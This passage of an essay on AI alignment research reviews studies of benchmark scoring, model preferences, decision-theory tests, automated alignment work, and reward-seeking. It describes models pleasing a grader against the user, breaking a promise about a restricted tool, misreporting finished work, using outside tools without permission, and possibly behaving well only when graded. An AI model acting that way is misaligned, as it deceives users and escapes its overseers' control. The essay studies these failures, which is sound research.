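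The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess had more than a 75% chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how the main existing benchmarks score answers, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

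Expected utility theory fully explains this incentive, since guessing maximizes the expected score on the metric that developers chose. A better theory of reasoning might make the guesses more accurate, but it would not remove the incentive to guess.

### Coherent preferences and uncertain cooperation

*Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits language models' preferences, fits utilities to them, and tests whether the value of a gamble matches its expected utility, as classical decision theory requires. The paper concludes that the models have coherent value systems that developers did not explicitly design.

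If this is right, training can produce something close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's ideal agent without anyone writing down the axioms. That is encouraging for capability but is little evidence of safety, because a coherent agent can have any goal. The utilities were also fitted to answers to questions, and a model may behave differently when it has a task to complete.

Newcomb-like problems have no agreed standard of correct behaviour, so DTBench, a test from the AI safety group Redwood Research, measures skill and opinion separately. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and he and his colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. According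 to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

That paper also tests what models do. It gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma along with a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was, and collected ten answers at each level. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

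- Six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%, as causal decision theory recommends.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but fell back to 0% at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every score.

The right threshold isn't obvious. With the FairBot payoffs, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent treats the score as the chance that the other player makes the same choice. If the other player otherwise defects whatever the agent does, cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. If the other player otherwise does the opposite of what the agent does, the score must be above 75%. Models' written reasoning contained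 both assumptions, the first more often.

Functional decision theory has no agreed way to judge similarity between algorithms, so it can't determine what a score of 80% should imply. An answer would help only if developers could also get their models to follow it.

### Learning to please the grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research published evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

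Such behaviour is usually hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the user asked for, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the user behave identically. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the two against each other:

1. They wrote fictional articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one way of writing Python code and OpenAI's leaders prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
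3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If the copy that believes graders like the style uses it 70% of the time and the other copy uses it 30%, the *grader gap* is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the developers would have a negative gap. If the documents only made the style more familiar, both rates would rise and the gap would stay the same.

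The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on. When they set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed close to zero, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

They checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. That version's grader gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

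The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version.

AIXI has the same flaw. A theory of logical uncertainty or counterfactuals would not have changed what o3's training rewarded. Ontology identification is more relevant because if designers could find "honesty" among a model's own concepts and make that its goal, they would depend less on a grader's opinion of what looks honest.

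A more accurate grader would help too, but might not be enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change a model's beliefs about what graders reward without changing its preferences.

### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet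 the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

The new model was more capable but less reliable than the old one, as Soares's argument would lead us to expect. But Jain described the symptoms without identifying a cause. The training may have rewarded finished tasks more than honest reports, which would be the same kind of problem as rewarding guesses. The tests caught both problems before the release, but OpenAI evidently couldn't predict from its training methods that the new model would be less honest.

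### Fixing known failures by trial and error

The best evidence for doing without new foundations is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In that study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, hallucination, concealed uncertainty and the exploitation of badly stated goals. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

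The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. Going from 60% to 90%, for example, closes three quarters of the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

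The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on another benchmark the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human method closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the work shows that people can reduce several well-understood failures by trial and error, without a new theory of reasoning.

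### Two readings of the failures

Someone who shares Dewey's doubts about MIRI's research can conclude that developers need better graders and benchmarks more than they need new foundations. Engineers built very capable systems without the missing theory. Where researchers have traced a failure to its cause, the cause has usually been the training goal, and existing theory was enough to explain it. When a failure was easy to measure, more training reduced it.

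Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, so Soares's side can answer that developers still don't know how to make a system reliable without a good measure of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

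METR's latest tests give some support to this worry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so current methods may improve this kind of judgement more slowly than coding or mathematics.

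Reward-seeking makes it harder to settle the disagreement by adding benchmarks. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to approve can score highly on every alignment test and still behave badly when nobody is grading it. Chen and colleagues' unseen benchmark guards against methods that fit only the known tests, but it can't rule out reward-seeking because it is also a test. Dewey's preferred alternative has the same weakness, since a system that learns from people's approval may learn to seek approval for its own sake.
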